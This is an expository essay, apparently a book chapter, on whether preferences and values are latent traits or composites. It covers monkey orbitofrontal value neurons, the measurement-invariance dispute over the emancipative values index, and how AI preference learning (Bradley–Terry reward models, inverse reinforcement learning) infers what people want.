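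Most of this research concerns the *common-currency hypothesis*, which holds that the brain represents the values of all options, however different, on a single scale, and that choices result from comparing those values. *Representations of Value in the Brain* traces the idea to economics, where such a scale is necessary for consistent choices. Value in this sense includes everything that makes a reward more or less desirable, including its size, probability and delay, and the effort it requires. For Ruth, it would correspond to V, the overall evaluation that combined the quiet, light and price of a flat.

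In humans, the evidence comes mainly from brain scans of the *orbitofrontal cortex*, which lies just above the eyes, and a neighbouring region. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the hypothesis, reports that activity there varies with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and the attractiveness of faces. Activity in part of the area also tracks the rate at which people trade money for the sight of an attractive face. But a scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether the same cells respond to both money and faces.

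### Monkeys, juice and single neurons

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single cells while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to the same amount of juice B. If the experimenters keep increasing the amount of B, the monkey eventually switches. A curve fitted to many such choices gives the exchange rate:

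P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁·log(q_B/q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ turns the sum in brackets into a probability. When the sum is zero, the probability is one half and the monkey is indifferent. Solving for the ratio of amounts at that point gives the relative value ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁). In one case ρ was 4.1, so one unit of A was worth 4.1 units of B. If the steepness a₁ were 3 (an invented figure), this monkey would choose three units of B over one of A 17 per cent of the time, and six units of B over one of A 87 per cent of the time.

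The exchange rate is a composite of choices, and a behaviourist could stop there. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad went on to compare it with the activity of 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. They found three main types of response:

- *Offer value* cells vary with the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
- *Chosen value* cells vary with the value of whatever the monkey takes.
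- *Chosen juice* cells vary with which juice it takes, but not with the amount.

The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen each juice was on or which way the monkey had to look.

Chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common scale. Such a cell should fire about equally when the monkey takes one unit of A and when it takes four of B, despite the differences in taste and volume. Evidence from satiety helps rule out the possibility that offer value cells register only how much of one juice is available. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys pairs of rewards, one of which lost its appeal faster as the animals consumed them. The monkeys' choices and the neurons' responses both shifted accordingly.

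### Changing the signal

We would expect these correlations if the signal causes the choice. But the neurons might instead reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain, or attention to an attractive juice might drive both the neurons and the choice. To test whether the signal causes choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through the area in three rhesus monkeys (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*). They switched the current on in about half of the trials, in an unpredictable order, so any systematic difference between trials with and without current must be due to the current.

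The researchers couldn't stimulate only the cells for one juice, because the cells for both juices are mixed together. So in their first experiment, they showed the two offers one after the other, for half a second each, and stimulated the area during only one of them. The table gives the probability of seeing an effect this large by chance.

| Current (microamps) | Offer on screen | Sessions | Shift in favour of the other offer | More variable choices |
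|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | First | 29 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 50 | First | 22 | 0.0006 | 0.20 |
| 100 or more | First | 29 | 0.000009 | 0.84 |
| 25 | Second | 17 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 50 | Second | 22 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 100 or more | Second | 25 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |

Strong current during one offer made the monkeys favour the other. Ballesta and colleagues infer that the current disrupted how the monkeys valued the offer on the screen. Strong current made choices more variable only when applied during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two.

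The second experiment tried to raise values rather than disrupt them. Both juices were on the screen together for one second, during which the researchers applied a weak current of 50 microamps. This should slightly increase the firing of offer value cells for both juices, which seems unlikely to favour either. But these cells show *range adaptation*. Their full range of firing rates stretches to cover whatever range of values the session contains, so the same extra firing stands for more value when the range is wide. If the current raises firing by δr, out of a full range of Δr, the relative value of A should change by

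δρ = (δr/Δr)·(ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B

where ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value for the two juices and u_B is the value of one unit of B. Suppose that the offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 units of B, the offers of B range from 0 to 4 units, and the current raises firing by 5 per cent of its range. A then gains 0.5 and B gains 0.2. If one unit of A was worth 2 units of B before, it is now worth 2.3.

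The choices of two monkeys over 96 sessions fitted this prediction. The shift in relative value correlated with the difference in ranges at about 0.34, so the difference accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the shifts. The current may have been more effective in some sessions than in others. The correlation was at least 0.45 in 31 sessions where the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. This suggests that the shift did not arise just because the monkeys fell back on the juice they chose most often, which tended to be the one with the wider range. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers also used the same juices and electrode position and changed only the ranges, and the shift again tended to follow the range.

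The weak current also generally made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when they choose something more valuable. One intervention thus affected two indicators in the way that a change in the juices' value would, although a more alert monkey might also respond faster.

This is close to the experiment needed in the dispute between Thoma and Beck, in which something changes the evaluation but not the considerations behind it. The current didn't change the juices, their amounts or, presumably, the monkey's thirst, but the choices still changed. If value were only a summary of choices, we would have no reason to expect the shift to depend on the range of offers.

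The current also affects other types of cells near the electrode. Ballesta and colleagues attribute the shift to offer value cells because chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the pattern of the results, since nobody stimulated the offer value cells alone.

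### Choosing without computing a value

Economists often say only that people choose *as if* they compared values. Milton Friedman's example was a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew the geometry. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) criticizes neuroscientists for assuming that the brain actually compares values. Hayden and Niv accept that people can calculate values when they need to, but deny that people usually choose this way.

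One reason for doubt is that simpler procedures can explain much of the same behaviour. With the *priority heuristic*, a person compares options on one attribute and moves to the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Ruth could reject a flat because it is noisier than another, without weighing noise against rent. In laboratory studies where participants decide what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute at a time. Someone who wanted a total for each option would finish looking at one option before moving to the next.

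Hayden and Niv also point out that animals can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In the *actor-critic* model, a "critic" learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. An "actor" becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected and less likely to repeat those that turned out worse. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. You can't tell from these weights that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

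A 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the winning pair's worse option and the losing pair's better option, they tended to take the losing pair's better option, which had been the right choice in its own pair but was clearly worth less. This is strong evidence against a single absolute scale in that task, but weaker evidence against values in general, because participants might have learned how good each option was compared with the average of its pair.

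### Other readings of the recordings

Hayden and Niv also argue that the recorded signals may not be values. Anything that influences choice, including attention and the vigour of a movement, will correlate with a value inferred from choice. In most experiments the animal also sees only a few options. If cells merely responded to the identity of each option, some would by chance fire most for the best option and least for the worst, and others would do the opposite. A purely random code for identity should produce roughly equal numbers of these two kinds of cell, but Ballesta and colleagues report that about three offer value cells increase their firing with value for every one that decreases it.

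In 1999, Tremblay and Schultz found that cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that such cells represent the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared. However, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports that the coding of a juice's value stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this finding but think most studies support a code that depends on the alternatives.

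Range adaptation is a further difficulty, because it means that the firing rates of offer value cells are not amounts of a common currency. In the example with ranges of 10 and 4, a cell firing halfway up its range stands for a value of 5 if it belongs to A and 2 if it belongs to B. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers doesn't change monkeys' preferences, and infers that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. If so, the values become comparable only after this correction.

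Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers of juice as they do to a single 0.10 ml offer. Hayden and Niv knew of no study that had tried this. Stimulation doesn't replace this test, because the current might have strengthened a learned tendency to pick each juice rather than a representation of its value. But the reflective model requires only that choices have a common cause, which could be either a value or a learned tendency, so its defenders can accept much of Hayden and Niv's argument against a common scale.

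### When researchers switch the area off

If value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex are necessary for choice, silencing the area should disrupt choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues silenced the middle part in rats and found no effect on choices (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). They had earlier found no effect for the outer part. Silencing the middle part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task, which shows that the method worked. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues reported that silencing the outer part in mice made relative values change erratically and choices more variable (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020).

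Results conflict even among studies of rats. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and a connected region deeper in the brain, to make economic choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task or environment, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including their value. On their view, animals can do without the area when they have experienced the values directly. This might explain why well-trained rats sometimes manage without it, but value would then be only one of several things the area helps to predict.

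More recent work has looked for the source of the signal. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) recorded from a region that processes taste and found neurons that represent the flavour, amount and value of the juice a monkey chose. It was still unknown where in the brain offer values are first computed.

### From one evaluation to a lasting preference

Even if all doubts about them were resolved, the juice experiments would show only that an evaluation lasting about a second causes the choice that follows it. In a news release from WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, Padoa-Schioppa suggests that the same circuit probably also operates when people choose a career or a spouse, but the experiments don't test this.

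Offer value cells also seem to be the wrong place to look for a lasting preference. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded from the same cells while monkeys chose between one pair of juices and then another. A cell that represented the value of one juice in the first block could represent the value of a different juice, such as cherry, in the second. The cells kept their role in the decision even when the juice they represented changed. If a monkey likes cherry juice year after year, the cause must lie at least partly elsewhere, perhaps in the connections that determine how strongly these cells respond to cherry.

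The same distinction applies to Ruth. Her evaluation of the mountain hut may cause her to book it, but that evaluation ends long before she chooses a restaurant table the following winter, so it can't directly cause both choices. The choices share a cause only if something lasting, such as a sensitivity to noise, contributed to both evaluations. The two evaluations could also have separate sources, or the holiday could have changed how she judges restaurants.

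Researchers could tell these apart by using the meditation course again, but tracking how Ruth evaluates flats, huts and tables for a year or more afterwards. A lasting shift in all these evaluations would be evidence of a standing preference. A one-second electric current can't provide that evidence, even if it reliably changes the next choice.

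## Are values traits or composites?

A liking for quiet may depend on a person's *values*. In survey research, these are broad priorities, such as security, tradition or independence, that guide people in many areas of life. Ruth might choose quiet places because she values security or independence, or because excitement matters little to her. Researchers have measured values in about a hundred countries and have argued about whether the scores are reflective or formative.

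### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures recognise ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition have compatible aims, so people who care about one usually care about the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-transcendence (concern for others) opposite self-enhancement (the pursuit of success and status). *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a summary by the company Resonate of studies in 37 countries, reports that both oppositions appear almost everywhere.

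A single common cause can't produce such a circle. Suppose the four regions are numbered 1 to 4 in order around it, and that opposite regions correlate at −0.5 while adjacent regions are uncorrelated (invented figures). The tetrad product r₁₃·r₂₄ is then 0.25, while r₁₂·r₃₄ and r₁₄·r₂₃ are both zero. A model with one latent variable requires all three products to be equal. Two latent variables would be enough, one for each pair of opposite regions. So the circle is evidence against a single trait behind all values, but each of the ten values could still be a separate trait that causes the answers to its own questions.

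The scoring adds a complication. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all of her ratings. What remains shows her priorities, much as a ranking would. But these scores always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. If k scores each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of r, then

k + k(k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1)

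For ten values, the average correlation must be −0.11, whatever people are like. A change in one rating also changes the scores for the other values. Suppose Ruth rates security at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and her average over the ten values is 4, so her score for security is +1. If she takes up climbing and her rating for stimulation rises from 1 to 6, her average rises to 4.5 and her score for security falls to +0.5, even though she cares about security as much as before. Her score for security is partly a composite of her other nine ratings, even if a separate trait causes each rating.

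Factor analyses of the separate values have had mixed results. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense* (Rudnev, 2016) explains that the items for any one value should be interchangeable, while the ten values together should cover the whole field. The European Social Survey had room for only 21 items, and Rudnev thinks its designers sacrificed reliability to keep that coverage. According to *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018), Davidov found in 2008 that this version did not work the same way in every country. Schwartz then proposed a revised questionnaire, which proved approximately comparable across European countries. These results are encouraging for a reflective model of each value, but they don't show whether people's answers have a common cause or influence one another.

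### The emancipative values index

The open dispute about measurement models concerns a different set of values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the World Values Survey to argue that growing prosperity leads people to care less about economic security and more about freedom and self-expression. His colleague Christian Welzel developed the theory further and built an index of *emancipative values*, which is meant to measure how much authority people claim over their own lives and grant to others. It averages 12 items, three for each of four components:

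- *Autonomy* is whether people want children to learn independence and imagination rather than obedience.
- *Choice* is how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- *Equality* is whether they reject the ideas that education matters more for boys, that men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs and that men make better political leaders.
- *Voice* is how much priority they give to free speech and to having more say in government, at work and in their communities.

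Alemán and Woods (2016) tested this index and Inglehart's earlier measure of self-expression values on survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that most of these scores can be compared only among a few rich Western countries.

### What invariance requires

A measure has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. To test for this, researchers usually fit a reflective model in each country:

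x_i = ν_i + λ_i·η + ε_i

The *intercept* ν_i (nu) is the expected answer to item i from someone whose η is zero. Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- *Configural* invariance requires the same items to have substantial loadings on the same latent variable in every country.
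- *Metric* invariance also requires each item's loading to be equal across countries, so that one unit of η means the same everywhere.
- *Scalar* invariance also requires equal intercepts. Researchers need it to compare countries' averages.

Suppose a survey measures how much people like quiet with three items, each scored from 0 to 10. People in country A average 6 on all three. People in country B like quiet slightly more, so they should average 6.5. But in B's language, the word for "quiet" in the third item also means "lonely", which lowers answers to that item by 3 points. B's averages are 6.5, 6.5 and 3.5, and its overall average is 5.5, so B appears to like quiet less than A. The third item has a lower intercept in B, which violates scalar invariance. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found in a simulation that unequal intercepts substantially distort differences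 between average scores, while unequal loadings have only small effects.

Here researchers could detect the problem from the other two items, but a bias that affects every item is harder to notice. In an example from Sokolov, people in two countries hold equally favourable views, which should give an average of about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in the first country prefer extreme answers and people in the second prefer the middle of the scale, the first average could move towards 4 and the second towards 3.

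Alemán and Woods used only 11 of the 12 items and grouped them into two components instead of four. They also covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with just one country in three of those four. Sokolov repeated the test with all 12 items and all ten zones and still found no configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the four components, only choice passed the stricter tests, under a method that tolerates small differences between countries.

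### The formative defence

Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015; journal version 2016) that critics were applying the wrong standard. They regard the index as "combinatory", their word for formative. It adds up people's support for freedom in several areas, and someone who supports it in one area doesn't have to support it in another. They also want to describe societies rather than individuals, so they judge the index by its links with outside variables such as economic development and the quality of institutions. Sokolov quotes their claim that their value measures explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in such variables across about 100 countries.

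Two survey items can correlate weakly across individuals but strongly across countries. Suppose that differences between countries make up 10 per cent of the variance in each item and are the same for both, while the answers of people within a country are unrelated. Across all individuals in the combined data, the items correlate at only 0.10. Averaging 1,000 people per country nearly cancels out the individual differences, and the country averages correlate at 0.99. This supports Welzel and Inglehart's point that a pattern can exist at the level of countries and be absent within them.

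Treating a value as a composite doesn't protect the index from biased items. If the mistranslated question about quiet is part of the composite, the composite is wrong too. Under either model, researchers need each answer to mean what they think it means.

In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) calls his alternative to invariance *compositional substitutability*. Two countries may reach similar totals through very different answers. He argues that if those totals produce the same outcomes, one mixture can substitute for the other. Rudnev had asked how wanting children to be independent could compensate for intolerance of homosexuality, since a score of 0.5 could mean wanting independent children but not tolerating homosexuality, the reverse, or a moderate amount of both. He also called formative logic "authoritarian", because the researcher decides what the concept is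 and no pattern in the answers can count as evidence against that decision. Welzel replied that, by this reasoning, medicine couldn't define health.

That is a fair defence of measuring how far people are from a chosen standard. But a doctor who knows only that a patient scores 0.5 for health doesn't know what to treat, and substitutability is a factual claim that may be false. If it holds for democracy, a given increase in any component should go with about the same increase in democracy. Sokolov compared countries' value scores with an index of effective democracy that Welzel and Inglehart had helped to create. The correlations were 0.81 for choice, 0.73 for equality, 0.58 for voice and 0.57 for autonomy, compared with 0.83 for the full values index. After he controlled for either choice or equality, voice no longer had a statistically significant association with democracy. Choice and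 equality together explained 66 per cent of the variation in democracy, almost as much as the full values index, which explained 69 per cent.

These results can't show that voice has no effect, because there are only 60 countries and the components are correlated. They do suggest that, for democracy, a country with much voice and little choice is not equivalent to one with little voice and much choice. Other components might matter more for a different outcome, as with any formative score whose weights depend on the outcome.

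Rudnev adds that prediction alone is a poor test of what an index means. One could simulate a random variable with any correlation with national income, and it could predict income well without measuring anyone's values. If researchers pick an index because it correlates with income, they also can't present that correlation as a discovery.

### Is the failure only arithmetic?

In *Non-Invariance*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued that much of the failure of invariance comes from answer scales with fixed endpoints. When country averages differ widely, arithmetic alone makes the correlations between items differ, even if everyone understands the questions the same way.

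We can see the effect by reducing two of the items to yes or no. Suppose half of a country's people accept divorce, 2 per cent accept homosexuality, and everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The two groups overlap as much as these percentages allow, yet the answers correlate at only √(0.02/0.98), or about 0.14. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation could reach 1.

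Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. Such a model assumes that each person has a continuous attitude and says yes once it passes a threshold, which can be higher for homosexuality than for divorce. In the example, it would estimate an almost perfect correlation between the two attitudes, though with great uncertainty if only 30 of 1,500 respondents accept homosexuality. The ceiling on positive correlations is real, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The index still failed when Sokolov used a method for ordered categories in 2018, and the ceiling can't explain why some of his loadings were negative.

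Meuleman and colleagues also find too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative. They add that outside variables can't establish comparability, because anyone who compares countries' scores with those variables has already assumed that the scores are comparable. If translation errors happened to lower the index mainly in poor countries, its correlation with national wealth would rise, and the faulty index would look better on Welzel's criterion than an accurate one. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the same general point in the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, though they too object to relying narrowly on any single statistical tool.

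In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain that the failure is an artefact of the scales and does not harm the index's predictions. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores. I think that is right for prediction. A score can help to forecast which countries will stay democratic even if nobody knows why it works. But to claim that people's values *cause* democracy, researchers need to know which values the score contains and whether bias accounts for part of the correlation.

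### Recovering the index from half of it

If the index is a composite, two countries can have the same score and almost nothing else in common, as in this invented case:

| Country | Autonomy | Choice | Equality | Voice | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An observer who knew only choice and equality would score A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, while one who knew only autonomy and voice would score A at 0.3 and B at 0.7. Neither could recover the index, so the index would fail the redundancy condition for a natural latent.

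Real countries are rarely like this. In Sokolov's data, choice correlates with the whole index at 0.92. If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone who knew only a country's choice score could correctly say whether its index is above average in about 87 per cent of cases. Part of this accuracy comes from choice being a quarter of the index, but if the four components were independent and equally variable, the figure would be only 67 per cent.

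Sokolov argues that this kind of redundancy supports a reflective model. If the next survey left out one component, Sokolov reasons, researchers could estimate each country's missing score from the other three, so the components seem to be interchangeable signs of one underlying variable. But researchers could make the same estimates if the components were correlated parts of a composite. Inglehart and Welzel's theory offers one reason for the correlations, since it holds that prosperity promotes all four components.

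Shared bias is another possible reason. Suppose two attitudes correlate at 0.3 across countries, and translation and answering habits add errors that vary as much between countries as the attitudes do. If the errors correlate at 0.9 and are unrelated to the attitudes, the observed correlation is (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6, twice the true one. Sokolov also found in a simulation that such errors can easily double a correlation. But when he corrected the choice scores for measurement error, their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country only weakened from −0.50 to −0.44.

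Sokolov's later work on democracy gives a better example of a formative measure. The World Values Survey includes questions about whether it is essential to democracy that religious authorities interpret the laws, or that the army takes over when the government is incompetent. Sokolov argues that a devout person may believe the first and a former soldier the second, without a general misunderstanding of democracy behind both. Across countries, the religious belief correlates most strongly with average religiosity (0.74) and the military one with political repression (0.80). He therefore accepts a formative reading, yet the country averages for the two beliefs still correlate at 0.77. Researchers could infer a good deal about a country's average on one belief from its average on the other, even though the two beliefs seem to have partly different causes.

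In 2018 Sokolov wrote that researchers can and generally must test whether formative measures are comparable. In slides for a 2021 talk, *Comparability of Formative Measures*, he called the available tests "somewhat conceptually self-contradicting" because they imitate the tests for reflective measures.

### When items cohere in some populations only

For individuals, the emancipative values index is much less redundant. Welzel and Inglehart measure how well its four components go together within a country using *Cronbach's alpha*, which for four components with an average correlation of r is roughly

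α = 4r / (1 + 3r)

Sokolov notes that alpha does not exceed 0.65 even in the most developed countries. An alpha of 0.65 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.32 between components. If all pairs correlate equally, two observers who each know a separate pair of a person's components would agree on whether she is above average in only 66 per cent of cases. If the components were unrelated, they would agree in about half.

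The components correlate more strongly in countries with more education and technology. Welzel and Inglehart take this as evidence that modernisation makes people's values more coherent. Sokolov replies that surveys may be more reliable in such countries. Attitudes could also influence one another more strongly there, as in a network model. Measuring each attitude twice, as in the work on risk preference, would show whether random error is hiding a connection. If people's answers were consistent and the components still didn't correlate, the attitudes would be separate.

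In that case, the same average would support different conclusions in different countries. Where the components are correlated, a woman's acceptance of divorce is some evidence that she also supports women in politics. Where they aren't, her index only measures how far she is, on average, from Welzel's standard, and researchers who want to know what she thinks about female politicians have to ask her directly. Combining the data from all countries would hide this difference. When Welzel ran a factor analysis on the combined answers from 95 countries, almost all the loadings exceeded 0.7, but differences between countries can produce high loadings even if the attitudes are unrelated within some of them.

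## What changes for a system that tries to learn what people want?

Survey researchers can ask a woman directly what she thinks of female politicians. An AI system meant to give people what they want often has to infer it from what they do, so its designers need a model that connects wants with behaviour, and they usually choose a reflective one.

### One reward behind every comparison

A standard method is to show people two options at a time, record which one they choose, and fit the Bradley–Terry model:

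P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) is the hidden *reward* of option a, a number for how good it is. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) notes that this kind of model underlies reward modelling in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where developers train a language model to give answers that a fitted reward function scores highly. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the reward of a replacing a person's position and the reward of b replacing a question's difficulty. The rewards explain the choices, and the choices are independent of one another once we know the rewards.

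This model is restrictive because it uses the same r(a) in every comparison that includes a. Suppose Ruth picks the lane flat over the river flat 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and the river flat over the flat above the bar 80 per cent of the time (4 to 1). Differences in reward add up, so the odds multiply, and the model predicts that she will pick the lane flat over the bar flat at odds of 12 to 1, or 92 per cent of the time. With 50 options, 49 differences in reward determine the probabilities for all 1,225 pairs.

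If the comparisons come from several people, there may be no such r. Guala's three professors produced a cycle in which each candidate beat another by two votes to one. The best-fitting rewards for that cycle are equal, so the model gives each candidate in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to whole courses of action, such as driving a car. An algorithm observes the behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, often by assuming that the probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility:

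P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)])

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes β as the person's rationality, from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling β and halving U gives the same choice probabilities, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the choices. This does no harm because the ranking of the options stays the same.

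### Reward and error

Changing the sign of both β and U also leaves every choice the same, but it reverses the ranking. Someone who reliably picks what she likes least behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who picks what she likes best. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general.

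They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that watching for longer can't help. Ruth's behaviour then has at least four explanations:

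- She likes quiet and plans fairly sensibly, with some human weaknesses.
- She wants nothing, and a fixed set of habits produces everything she does.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
- She hates quiet, and plans so perversely that she keeps ending up with it.

Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour. The explanations that attribute her behaviour to pure habit or to a reward for whatever she does contain little else, so they are among the shortest. The sensible explanation must also specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine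 and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, though they don't prove it. The perverse explanation differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so the two are almost the same length.

Observing a perfectly rational person in many different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this need not work for an irrational person. The conditions for a natural latent suggest how much ambiguity such observations could remove. Suppose we look for a reward that each half of Ruth's settings reveals (redundancy) and that accounts for everything the two halves share (mediation). A reward that lists her actions fails redundancy, because the list for flats doesn't contain the list for restaurants. A reward of zero fails mediation, because it leaves the connection between her flats and her restaurants unexplained.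 But the reversed reward passes both tests whenever the sensible one does, because natural latents can differ in their labels, and "likes quiet" and "hates quiet" can label the same variable. Two systems could then make identical predictions about Ruth, while one books her a quiet room and the other a noisy one.

Redundancy also cannot remove an error that affects every setting. Suppose Ruth would pay 10 euros a month to avoid a decibel of noise, and judges noise correctly. Tom would pay only 8 euros but thinks every difference in noise is 25 per cent larger than it is, so they make the same choices in every setting. If a system moves each of them to a flat that is ten decibels quieter and costs 90 euros a month more, Ruth gains the equivalent of 10 euros a month and Tom loses the same amount. We could detect Tom's error by asking him to estimate some noises, but only if we assume that he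 is trying to answer correctly.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone can't supply them. They think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine might avoid the problem by assuming *resource rationality*. It would treat many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought. But resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann had already judged related ideas extremely difficult to apply in practice.

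### Building a utility function from fragments

In 2019 Armstrong outlined a mostly formative research agenda. It starts from *partial preferences*, each of which compares two situations in a person's mental model along a single dimension, such as being rich rather than poor. A system would find them by asking brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. It would then extend them to new situations, weight them and add them up into one utility function. *Meta-preferences*, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

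Suppose Ruth's desire to wake up without traffic noise has a weight of 0.6 and favours the lane flat, while her desire to live near her friends has a weight of 0.5 and favours the river flat. The lane flat ranks higher. But Ruth also wishes she were less of a hermit. If the designers let this wish reduce the weight of quiet by a quarter, to 0.45, the river flat ranks higher. The system might learn how strongly Ruth holds the wish by asking her, but the designers have to decide how much a wish of that strength may change the other weights.

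Such a system can still be wrong about the fragments, because Ruth either makes these comparisons in her head or she doesn't. But there is no further hidden preference for the total to match, so the system can't get the total wrong in the way that a thermometer gets a temperature wrong. Armstrong says that even treating the mental comparisons as her preferences is a choice that nothing in the universe forces us to make. He wants a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an agent modifies itself, not because he thinks people have one. He also accepts that many rules for combining the fragments are possible, and hopes that they would all avoid disasters. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. A cleaner rule could give Ruth a different flat,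 but that wouldn't mean the first rule had got her preference wrong.

The fragments of preference may also not cover every case. One critic of the agenda values happy experiences but has no way to tell which physical systems have them. He doubted that standard machine learning could extend his preference to physical systems, and Armstrong agreed that it can't yet.

### Values without an exchange rate

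A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the things a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that there always is one. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not find them equally good. If they were equally good to her, a slightly higher wage in one country should make her prefer it, but it may not. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it gives the two countries equal rewards if she chooses each half the time.

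They argue more broadly against the view that preferences adequately represent what people value and that AI systems should aim to satisfy them. They point out that researchers sometimes treat a utility function as a summary of preferences and sometimes as the thing that generates them. The first use is close to treating it as a composite, and the second to treating it as a reflective latent variable. Either way, the utility function leaves out people's reasons. Two tenants may both prefer the flat on the lane, one for the quiet and the other for the garden, but they will disagree if the landlord paves over the garden.

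Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as how restful or how sociable a flat is. She then weighs these evaluations against each other to form an overall evaluation, and finally she decides. This resembles the MIMIC model, except that the overall evaluation can change with the context or be incomplete. They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

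*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. If a rental app shows Ruth only flats above bars until she gets used to them, her later choices may be good evidence of what she now prefers, but they are not good evidence that the app has served her well.

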